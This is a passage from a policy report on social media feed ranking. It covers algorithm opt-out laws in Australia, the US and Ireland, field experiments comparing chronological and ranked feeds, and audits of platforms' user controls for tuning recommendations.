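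The announcement leaves open which feed people would get if they ignored the notification, which could matter more than any other part of the design. Suppose 30% of users respond, and 40% of those choose the feed of followed accounts. If everyone else keeps the ranked feed, 12% of users will have left it, compared with 82% if everyone else is moved to followed accounts. If the app will not open until people choose, about 40% should leave the ranked feed, provided that those who would have ignored the notification have similar tastes. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the September draft required platforms to provide such tools "as directed by the Minister", so much may depend on later decisions.

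How often platforms repeat the notice will also matter. A single notice could raise uptake sharply in the month it appears. But if a platform changed its ranking a year later, people who disliked the new version would again have to find the switch themselves. Repeating the notice every year, or after each major change to the ranking, would make opt-outs more responsive, though it would cause some annoyance.

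The act passed the House of Representatives by 97 votes to 43 and the Senate by 36 to 23. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the government raised the maximum penalty from 109 million Australian dollars to 5% of a company's global revenue in a deal with the Greens. For a company with revenue of $200 billion, the maximum would be $10 billion. If this maximum applies to the feed rules, it is roughly a thousand times the Dutch cap.

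The main objection to the act concerns free speech. The opposition argued in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft gave the communications minister too much power over what Australians can see. Its leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the act if the party wins the 2028 election. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, quotes the US embassy's concern about "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". Albanese replied that Australians would now decide what they see. A choice between two feeds removes no posts, so the objection applies more directly to the act's duties on harmful content. It would also apply to the feed rules if a minister used them to impose one feed on everyone.

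An expert in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* objected that an all-or-nothing choice does not suit people who want a few recommendations among the posts from accounts they follow. With only those two options, many may keep the ranked feed even though they would prefer a milder version.

The newest opt-out in the United States comes from a lawsuit. In August 2026 Meta settled claims that it had harmed young users with the attorneys general of 48 states (all but Florida and New Mexico), the District of Columbia and three territories. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved the settlement the same day. According to Meta (2026), teenagers will be able to make a non-personalised feed their default, the company will periodically remind them of the option, and parents can require it. Most of the terms last ten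 years, and an independent auditor will check compliance annually for the first five.

Instagram is introducing an algorithm opt-out this month for US users aged 13 to 17. Those who choose it will see only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order, on the home page, in Reels or in both, but they can still open the ranked feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Adults do not get the new setting (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*).

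The settlement turns on many of its other protections by default. Teenagers start with a two-hour daily limit that they can turn off only with a parent's permission, and with a block on the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. But they also start with the ranked feed. Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, said in ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) that the settlement should have turned recommendation algorithms off by default. The evidence on defaults supports his criticism, since most teenagers will probably keep the feed they start with. Parents may not make much difference either, since internal documents from the American lawsuits show that few teenagers' accounts had parental controls.

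The reminders are more promising. They reach people who have never opened the settings, and because they recur, they could also reach a teenager who has grown tired of the ranked feed since the last reminder. Their effect will depend on how often they appear and how Meta words them, and Meta has a stake in both.

Kopp (2026), in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, raises a broader objection on behalf of the Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group. Kopp argues that Meta still profits from holding young people's attention because it earns nearly all its money from advertising. The feed option does leave the ranking objective unchanged. The time limit may affect that objective more, because Meta gains less from a more absorbing feed once a teenager has reached two hours. This would apply only to teenagers who use the apps enough to reach the limit and whose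 parents keep it in place.

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving under-18s a personalised feed unless a parent consents. Teenagers there get a feed without profiling by default, rather than having to opt out. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025.

A trade association for technology companies challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that judges could not decide how the feed rules applied to particular companies unless those companies took part in the case. Meta then filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) on 13 November. The central question is whether a company expresses something of its own when software selects posts for each user, and the answer may differ between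 platforms. The laws also raise a privacy concern for adults, because a platform can treat minors differently only if it can tell which users are minors.

An Irish bill would make recommendations without profiling the default for adults too. The *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025* (2026), from the left-wing party People Before Profit, would require video-sharing platforms to get an adult's consent before using recommendations based on profiling, and to offer alternatives. Platforms could not use recommender algorithms at all for under-18s or for people whose age they did not know. One legal obstacle is that the DSA leaves EU countries little room to add their own rules on matters it already covers.

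Under an opt-in rule of this kind, people who did nothing would get the non-profiled feed, so a platform would have to persuade them to join the ranked one. It could offer a ranking that people liked better, which would give it some reason to change what the ranking optimises. But it could also ask for consent constantly or make the non-profiled feed dull. A law that changed the default would therefore still need rules on design, much like those that Bits of Freedom and EDRi are trying to enforce.

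## What field experiments find when ranking is switched off

Clearer switches and new defaults would take more people out of the ranked feed, but that would protect them only if the replacement suited them better. Comparing people who opted out with people who didn't can't show whether it does, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Several research teams have therefore assigned people to feeds at random. In these experiments, people generally spent less time on a platform when its ranking was switched off, but the change had no detectable effect on their opinions.

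### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to run experiments with outside academics. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the method. In August 2020, Meta put survey invitations at the top of people's feeds. American adults who accepted could take five surveys and let the researchers see what they did on the platform and elsewhere online. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group had a chronological feed while a control group kept the ranked one. Meta changed the feeds itself, so participants did not have to find a setting or keep returning to it.

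People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and they liked, commented and reshared less. Part of that time went to other apps. Over the three-month study, they spent 2.19 hours (36%) more on TikTok and 5.63 hours (20%) more on YouTube, or about a minute and a half more a day on TikTok and just under four minutes more on YouTube.

The posts they saw also changed. On Facebook, the share from sources that matched a participant's politics fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side from 20.7% to 18.7%. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports that people saw more from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences, and more political content overall. Uncivil content fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. The results were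 likely mixed because sorting by time removes everything the ranking does, including any rules that push unreliable sources down.

None of this led to a detectable change in people's political attitudes. Those with the chronological feed were no less polarised on issues or in their feelings about the two parties. They were about as well informed about the election and the news, and about as likely to vote. Iyer suggests this may be because three months is too short for attitudes to shift, or because participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which could affect what those friends posted and shared.

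The volunteers were probably unusual too. In a companion experiment that removed reshared posts, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American monthly user. Michael Wagner, an academic the project appointed as its observer, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had too much influence over the choice of research questions.

### A ranked feed that changed during the experiment

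During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argued that readers could therefore mistake the emergency ranking for the usual one.

In another set of data from Meta, on views of links to news sites, untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% in the period from election day, 3 November, until the following March. This fall matters because Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one.

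Suppose the ranked feed showed 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had already reduced the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the usual ranking would have shown roughly 78, which is 22% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer.

The true correction could be larger or smaller. Nearly six weeks of the thirteen-week experiment had passed by election day, so the changes may have affected only the later part. The two datasets also define untrustworthy sources differently. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that false claims about the election may have surged at the same time, in which case the 24% understates the effect of the changes.

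Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat answers the objection in principle, but readers can apply it only if they know that the ranking did change. The finding on attitudes has the same limit. It compares a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had partly cleaned up, so it could have missed an effect of the usual ranking.

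The dispute also shows how much these experiments depend on the company. The researchers registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not do the same for changes to their algorithms. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

The most informative experiment for judging opt-outs took place without the platform's help. X already let people choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

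The survey company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel in July 2023, and 6,043 people who used X at least several times a month completed the first survey. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. Of these people, 4,965 completed a second survey, on average seven weeks later.

At the start, 3,759 people (76%) were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 1,206 (24%) were using the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on each group, and in each about half the people had to switch to the other feed.

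Most participants stayed on the feed the researchers assigned them. A browser extension recorded the feed setting for some participants, and 89% of these were on their assigned feed. In the full sample, 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. The results below compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they complied, so they slightly understate the effect of changing feeds.

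| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

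Turning the ranking on had a statistically significant effect on engagement and every measure of policy and news attitudes. Turning it off had no significant effect on anything in the table, although the small fall in engagement came close to significance. Neither change affected life satisfaction.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. In the raw answers, 41% of people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

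Weak data do not explain the lack of an effect in the right-hand column. Three times as many people began on the ranked feed, so the estimates for turning it off are more precise than those for turning it on. If opting out had undone the effect of the ranking, the combined measure would have fallen by about 0.12, and the data rule out a fall that large.

The extension also collected the first 100 posts that each person would see in each feed. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of the ranked posts and 27% of the chronological ones, while political activists supplied 27% and 22% respectively. Conservative posts gained more from the ranking than liberal ones did.

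This could have happened without X intending any political effect. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranking promotes whatever political content is most engaging, and that in this setting such content happened to be conservative. If so, the same ranking objective could favour other views in another country or year.

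### The accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking has a lasting effect because it changes which accounts people follow. They collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one were more likely to follow conservative political activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. There was no such difference for liberal accounts or news outlets. People who had moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one had lists much like those of people who had kept the ranking, so they had not dropped the accounts they already followed.

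A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so its content depends on whom the user chooses to follow. The researchers examined what participants would have seen in the chronological feed at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had used. For people who had begun on the chronological feed, seven weeks of ranking raised the share of posts from conservative accounts by 9 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 24%. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way beforehand.

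This part of the evidence is thin. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, and if a quarter of them had begun on the chronological feed, the comparison involves about 150 people. The explanation is also incomplete, because people's feeds did change when they turned the ranking off. They saw many more posts from news outlets, fewer from liberal activists and about as many conservative posts, but their opinions stayed the same. Persistent follows may explain part of this, and opinions may also be slow to move back.

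The other difficulty is that the researchers did not assign people's starting feeds. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Turning the ranking on still had a different effect from turning it off when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such traits. But they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly to the ranked one.

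Many of those people had probably used the ranked feed before, since it was the default. For them, the experiment tested a return to the ranking rather than a first encounter with it. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study does not show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform. Randomly assigning new users to a first feed, and later moving some of them to the other, would avoid both problems.

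Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether give the explanation some indirect support. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, deactivating it before the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Unlike a chronological feed, deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow. But it also cuts them off from everything else on the platform, so these results cannot show that losing the followed accounts caused the changes.

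If the explanation is right, an opt-out protects people less the longer they have used the ranked feed. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts they found on their own and 40 they found through the ranked feed. If the 40 post three times as often as the others, then after the person opts out, they will supply 55% of the chronological feed. The platform's ranking objective will still have helped determine more than half of what the person sees, although it no longer sets the order.

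A platform could reduce this problem by showing people who opt out which accounts they first found through recommendations, and letting them unfollow those accounts in one step. Starting new users on a chronological feed would avoid much of the problem, at least until they turned ranking on. A notice can do much less for someone who has used the ranked feed for ten years.

### Random posts on an Indian video platform

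A chronological feed needs a list of followed accounts, but people on video apps often follow few. The alternative to the ranked feed may then be an unpersonalised selection, such as the popular videos that TikTok shows Europeans who opt out. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested such a feed on an Indian platform with about 200 million users. Kalra calls the platform TipTop, a pseudonym, and describes it as similar to TikTok.

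From February 2023 until the end of the year, the platform replaced personalised recommendations with random ones for 1% of its users, about two million people. Another 3% served as a control group. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know about this one. The experiment therefore avoids two weaknesses of the American studies, in which participants had volunteered and could have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The main analysis covers 231,814 Hindi-language users who had been active before the experiment.

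Like X's, TipTop's system matches posts to a list of numbers that represents each person's tastes. For people in the treatment group, the company replaced this list with numbers drawn at random from close to the control group's average, so they saw roughly what the system would pick for an average user. The new feed was much like a popularity feed that keeps the platform's engagement weights.

Time on the platform fell by 35% in a month, from almost seven hours to about four and a half. The number of posts viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212. If both averages describe the same people, they spent about a quarter less time on each post, which suggests they were skipping more.

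Kalra focused on toxic posts, identified by an automated classifier and mostly hostile to India's Muslim minority. People with the random feed saw 27% fewer of these on average, but exposure fell for some users and rose for others. Users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment now saw about half as many as similar users in the control group. Those who had seen the fewest went from 10 a month to 13, because their personalised feed had been shielding them. A feed made for the average user shows everyone the average amount of toxic content, so these users would see more of it if they opted out.

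People also partly offset the change. They shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but became 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. A follow-up survey of more than 8,000 users, large enough to detect a change of about five percentage points, found no difference in political attitudes. Users who had previously seen the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms. An opt-out may therefore move some harmful viewing to other platforms and reduce the total by less than one platform's data indicate.

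The change reduced the platform's advertising revenue. Kalra estimates that the average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts for each rupee lost. Users usually saw 19 toxic posts, and a 27% reduction is about five, so the loss was around two rupees per user per month. Under the earlier revenue model, the gap between a user in the ranked feed and one outside it was large in proportion to use, but small in money.

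Use fell much more on TipTop than on X, where people who turned the ranking off reported only slightly less engagement. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the difference makes sense because people who switch to a chronological feed on X keep the accounts they chose, while those on TipTop lost all personalisation. How much users and the company lose from an opt-out depends heavily on what replaces the ranking.

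A more recent trial compared feeds that the researchers had built. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that 2,000 American Bluesky users spent eight weeks on a chronological feed, one that imitated the engagement ranking of large platforms, or one that reduced the influence of extreme users. Because the researchers wrote the engagement ranking, they knew exactly what they were comparing the chronological feed with, and nobody could change the ranking without their knowledge. However, their ranking was less realistic than those at Meta or X because it lacked the data and years of tuning behind them.

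### Instagram's figures

Companies run far more of these tests than academics can, and executives occasionally mention the results. On 10 September 2026, while Australia was consulting on its new feed rules, Adam Mosseri of Instagram told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch the ranking off. He added that satisfaction scores drop sharply, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. He was speaking at the launch of a promotional series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms shape their experiences, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*.

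Both claims are company statements without published data. "As much as 50%" gives the largest fall, not the typical one. If five tests had found falls of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%, the statement would be true even though the average fall was 20%. It is unclear how Instagram measured engagement, how long the tests lasted, and whether people chose the chronological feed or the company assigned them to it. People who asked for an unranked feed may react quite differently from people who were switched to one without asking.

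Mosseri also explained the drop. In remarks quoted by Schoon (2026) in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, he said a chronological feed becomes "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers", which drown out creators and, even more, friends. This is plausible, because sorting by time gives more space to accounts that post more often. Suppose someone follows 190 friends who each post once every two days and 10 brands that each post ten times a day. The friends produce 95 posts a day and the brands 100, so brands fill more than half the feed although they are 5% of the accounts.

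The Next Web replies that Instagram helped create the problem, since its ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting so much. An app could also address the problem without ranking posts by predicted engagement. It could limit each account to a few posts a day, or offer a chronological feed of friends only.

### Does less use mean a worse feed?

Mosseri treats lower engagement as evidence that the chronological feed is worse. Kalra similarly takes the fall in time spent on TipTop as a sign that people value personalisation. Australian ministers might call the same fall a success, because one of their aims is for people to spend less time on social media. The fall alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

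In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain why by modelling a user who has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, weighing what it expects to get against other ways of spending the time. Once the app is open, the impulsive side can keep the user scrolling after the reflective side would have stopped, and the platform sees only how much the user scrolls.

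A simplified version with invented numbers shows how far engagement and considered preference can diverge. Each worthwhile post gives the user 2 units of value, minus 1 for the time spent reading it, for a net gain of 1. Once the worthwhile posts run out, each further post gives no value but takes the same time, for a net loss of 1. The user's reflective side then wants to stop, but with probability p the impulsive side reads one more post. The same probability applies after each extra post, so the expected number of extra posts is p / (1 − p).

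| Feed | Worthwhile posts | p | Extra posts | Total read | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed that is hard to put down | 12 | 0.9 | 9 | 21 | 3 |
| Ranked feed that finds better posts | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| Chronological feed | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

Someone who switches from either ranked feed to the chronological one reads 48% fewer posts. The switch triples the value of a visit for a person leaving the feed that is hard to put down, but cuts it by more than half for a person leaving the feed that finds better posts. A company that recorded only posts read would see the same result in both cases.

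The reflective side opens all three feeds because each has a positive value overall. So people's repeated return to a ranked feed shows only that it is better for them than not opening the app, not that it is the best feed for them. In the example, p would have to rise above about 0.92 before the feed that is hard to put down became worse than not opening the app.

To tell the cases apart, researchers need some measure of what people think on reflection. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked, for each post, whether the person wanted to see posts like it.

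Participants did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had chosen. The ranked feed also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and its posts left people feeling worse about the other side. Yet Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's randomised experiments, the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. For political posts at least, the content that held people's attention differed from the content they said they wanted.

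Survey answers have their own bias, since people may claim more serious tastes than they have. Respondents also judged posts one at a time, which is different from using a feed over time. Their preferences about political posts are weak evidence of what they want from sport, music or news of friends, where ranking may well serve them better than chronological order.

Mosseri's remark about satisfaction is therefore more relevant than the 50% figure, because people answering a satisfaction survey at least give a judgement. If Instagram published the questions and results, they could be strong evidence against chronological feeds. The timing of the survey would matter too, since a chronological feed may seem worse until people update which accounts they follow. It would also help to know whether people regretted the time they spent in each feed, since someone can enjoy a visit and still wish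 it had been shorter.

People who leave the ranked feed could benefit from using the platform less, even if the feed is duller, if they spend the saved time asleep or with friends. But if they spend it on another platform's ranked feed, as some did in the 2020 study, they have only switched to a feed that serves a different company's objective.

### What would happen if many people switched

All these experiments are reliable because they change the feed for only a small group. On TipTop, the 1% of users with random feeds were too few to affect what creators posted, so any difference from the control group came from the feed. But a law that moved half of a country's users to another feed would also change what creators posted, and an experiment on 1% of users cannot measure that effect.

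X's ranking favours posts likely to draw shares and replies, which can reward provocation. A chronological feed orders posts only by time, so creators get seen by posting often and at busy times. In the earlier example, if the ten brands doubled their output, they would fill 68% of the feed instead of 51%. A person who switches alone still sees posts that people wrote for the ranking. If everyone switched, posts might be less provocative and more repetitive, and nobody knows which change would matter more.

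Widespread opt-outs would also change what people reshare. In the 2020 study, participants' chronological feeds still contained posts that friends had found in their own ranked feeds and reshared. The ranking therefore affected both groups, so comparing them could have understated its influence. If fewer people used the ranked feed, fewer of these posts would reach people who had left it.

Total posting could fall too. Mummalaneni et al. (2026) analysed an experiment that boosted some creators' posts, and found that each additional engagement led a creator to spend more time on the platform over the following two weeks. If people with chronological feeds like and comment less, creators may lose interest and post less. Suppose a trial finds that switching to a chronological feed cuts use by 20%. If every 10% fall in use led creators to post 4% less, and every 10% fall in posts cut use by another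 5%, the fall in use would eventually reach 25%.

The benefit of a boost to one producer in the same experiment does not predict what would happen if the platform boosted all of them. A boost helps a producer by moving their posts above other people's. As Mummalaneni et al. point out, boosting every producer equally would leave the order unchanged.

Researchers could get closer to the full effect by randomising groups of people who mostly follow one another, such as the users in a town or the speakers of a minority language. Friends in the same group would then have the same feed, and local creators would have a reason to adapt. A national rule could act as a larger but less controlled test if enough people changed feeds. Even then, a creator with 5% of their audience in Australia would have little reason to post differently if every Australian left the ranked feed, because the other 95%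 would still find their posts through it.

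## Platform controls that adjust the ranking

Platforms increasingly offer tuning controls for people who are tired of one subject, or of arguments in general, but still want personal recommendations. These controls range from a "not interested" button to a box where users describe in ordinary language what they want to see. Whether a tuning control affects the ranking objective depends on where its input enters the system.

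### Where a control enters the ranking

A control can filter out some candidate posts before the system scores them, give the predictive model extra information about the user, or change the weights in the score. In the invented example below, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, and the user has asked for less politics because the arguments wear them out. The extra information cuts the predicted probabilities for the political post by four fifths, and the weight change lowers the reply weight from 10 to 1.

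| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Original score | Filter on politics | Extra input | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.85 | Removed | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Football argument | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Match report | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Recipe | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

With the filter or the extra input, the user sees less politics, but a football argument tops the feed. The system still ranks posts by predicted engagement, and replies still count ten times as much as likes. With the new weights, both arguments drop below the recipe and the match report. Only the new weights change the ranking objective, and only for this user.

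An extra input may have less effect than the table suggests. The model is trained to predict accurately, so a request for less politics lowers a political post's score only if people who make such requests engage less with politics. If they keep replying to political posts, an accurate model will learn to give the request little weight. A filter avoids this problem because it removes the post whatever the model predicts.

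Feedback buttons often combine a user's input with a weight set by the platform. According to Meta (2022), a model estimated whether a person would choose Facebook's "Show More" or "Show Less" button if asked about a post, and the estimate raised or lowered the post's ranking score. By adding this term to the score, Meta slightly changed the objective for everyone. A user who pressed a button changed the estimates but could not change how much they counted. X likewise sets the penalty for a "not interested" tap.

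A topic slider could also multiply the score of every post on a subject by the same factor. That would make the subject more or less prominent in one user's feed but keep its posts in the same order relative to each other, so the most argumentative football post would still rank above a match report.

### What the current controls offer

Instagram's main tuning control, Your Algorithm, shows users the topics the system has inferred they are interested in and lets them add or remove topics. According to Social Media Today, Instagram began testing it on Reels in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and brought it to the main feed in June. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) adds that a change made in one place applies to all three.

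Instagram's Adam Mosseri explained in a June post, which appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, that language models can now take a cluster of posts that the ranking system treats as similar and name what they have in common. The names let users see and correct what the system has inferred about them.

Facebook introduced a similar control on 13 October. According to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, users can edit a list of topics or type a request into a chatbot prompt, and the feed responds immediately. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". This could resolve an ambiguity that Meta described in 2022. Someone who chose "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new car might have wanted fewer posts by the cousin or fewer about cars.

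Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, describes the controls on Threads and TikTok. The table compares them with those on Instagram and Facebook.

| Control | What users can ask for | How long it lasts or how far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | More or less of a topic | Main feed, Reels and Explore |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | More or less of a topic, or a request in the user's own words | Main feed and Reels |
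| Threads, Dear Algo and Your Algo | More or less of a topic, in a public post or privately | One, three or seven days in the private version |
| TikTok, Manage Topics | More or less of broad subjects such as sport or dance, set with sliders | The "For You" feed |
| TikTok, Smart Keyword Filters | No posts with a chosen word or related words | The "For You" feed |

X and YouTube have worked on similar tools. In December, Tubefilter (2025) compared Instagram's control to theirs and reported that X's would run on Grok, the chatbot built into X.

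Companies rarely explain where these controls enter the ranking. Keyword filters clearly act on the candidates. Two of the settings in Meta's *User Control* do too. One hides suggested posts containing chosen words, and the other stops all suggested posts for 30 days. Topic requests are harder to place, because a platform could treat them as inputs, multipliers or both. None of the controls in the table lets users make replies or viewing time count for less. A request for calmer posts would come closest, and Mosseri said in June that Instagram was working on requests for "different moods or vibes".

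Instagram's control also did not let users choose posts from accounts they follow, an option many wanted. When a reporter asked it for "posts from people I follow" at the June launch, it found no results, according to Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. It could handle only topics such as "rescue dogs". Later that month, Mosseri showed prototypes that would open the control with a swipe in the feed, and The Next Web reported that the most popular comments asked for posts from followed accounts instead.

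People who want those posts can open Instagram's separate "Following" feed, but they cannot use Your Algorithm to ask for a ranked feed with, say, twice as many posts from friends. Such a request would change the balance between friends and strangers, which affects the company's business more than the choice between rescue dogs and football does. Mosseri acknowledged in the same post that following accounts had "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape the feed, and said Instagram was working on requests for particular people.

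### How many people use them

Staff from several platforms pooled what they knew in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Most of the platforms reported that no more than a few percent of users actively used ranking controls, not counting the choice of whom to follow. Some had raised that share by introducing the controls to new users, prompting people during a visit or putting a button on every post.

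Far more people press a button at least once. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that about 29% of 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, had given negative feedback on at least one video. But half of the users had watched more than 4,600 videos during the period, so most people had watched a great many without ever rejecting or reporting one. The two figures are compatible if most people who try a button don't use it regularly.

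No usage figure for Your Algorithm seems to be public. Social Media Today predicted that people would not use it and suggested that Meta was counting on this, since heavy use could reduce the time people spend in the app. Mosseri's prototypes suggest otherwise, since Meta would have little reason to put the control in the feed if it wanted nobody to use it.

Low use matters less for a feedback button than for an opt-out, because one person's taps can affect other people's feeds. Meta had a few orders of magnitude fewer "Show More" and "Show Less" taps than likes, and a typical user might press one of the buttons once a month. Meta therefore trained its model first on related tasks, such as predicting likes, and then on the taps. The model could estimate how people who had never pressed either button would respond by comparing them with people who had similar histories.

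A small group of users can therefore influence the whole ranking if the company gives their answers substantial weight. Opting out does nearly the reverse, because people who opt out stop supplying reactions to ranked posts. However, people who press the buttons may have different tastes from those who don't. In *USM* (2024), TikTok researchers dealt with a similar problem in user surveys by correcting for differences in who responds and which videos they see. After TikTok used the resulting model in its ranking, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, which are small changes, but they reached people who had never answered a survey.

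### Audits of YouTube's buttons

*Does this button work?*, published in 2022 by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, is the largest independent test of feedback buttons. For the study, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, Mozilla divided the volunteers into groups and tested four signals. When someone pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube the signal assigned to that person's group. In a control group, the button did nothing.

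The researchers then checked whether YouTube still recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. They reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos and used a machine learning model to classify the rest. Compared with doing nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, a spokesperson said that the controls act on a particular video or channel and do not block a whole topic. This is a fair description of "Don't recommend channel", but a weaker defence of "Not interested", because a person who rejects a video has already seen the recommendation and presumably wants to avoid others like it.

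A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), found a much larger effect. In August 2022, its automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then spent 40 rounds trying to get rid of the topic by a single method. The researchers recorded the top ten homepage recommendations before and after.

"Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted topic on average. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77%, and "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%, while the topic grew by about a third in accounts that did nothing. Each average covers four topics with five accounts per topic, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but "Not interested" significantly reduced all four topics.

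Repetition probably explains much of the gap between 11% and 88%. Mozilla measured what happened after ordinary people rejected a video and carried on using YouTube as usual, while Liu and colleagues' accounts pressed the button in every round where the topic appeared and watched nothing else. If each press removed 5% of a topic's remaining recommendations, 40 presses would remove 87%, but a user would hardly notice the first and could reasonably conclude after three or four that the button did nothing.

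The audits also differ on which button works best, which may be because they measured different things. After Liu and colleagues' accounts used "Don't recommend channel", almost no videos from the rejected channels remained, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16% to 24% of recommendations. Mozilla looked for videos similar to a single rejected one. These often come from the same channel, so this measure would favour a button that blocks channels.

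None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video. The researchers collected these recommendations while playing a video on the unwanted topic, so YouTube may have been responding, reasonably, to that video. Still, a user who has cleared a topic from the homepage could return to it through a single video.

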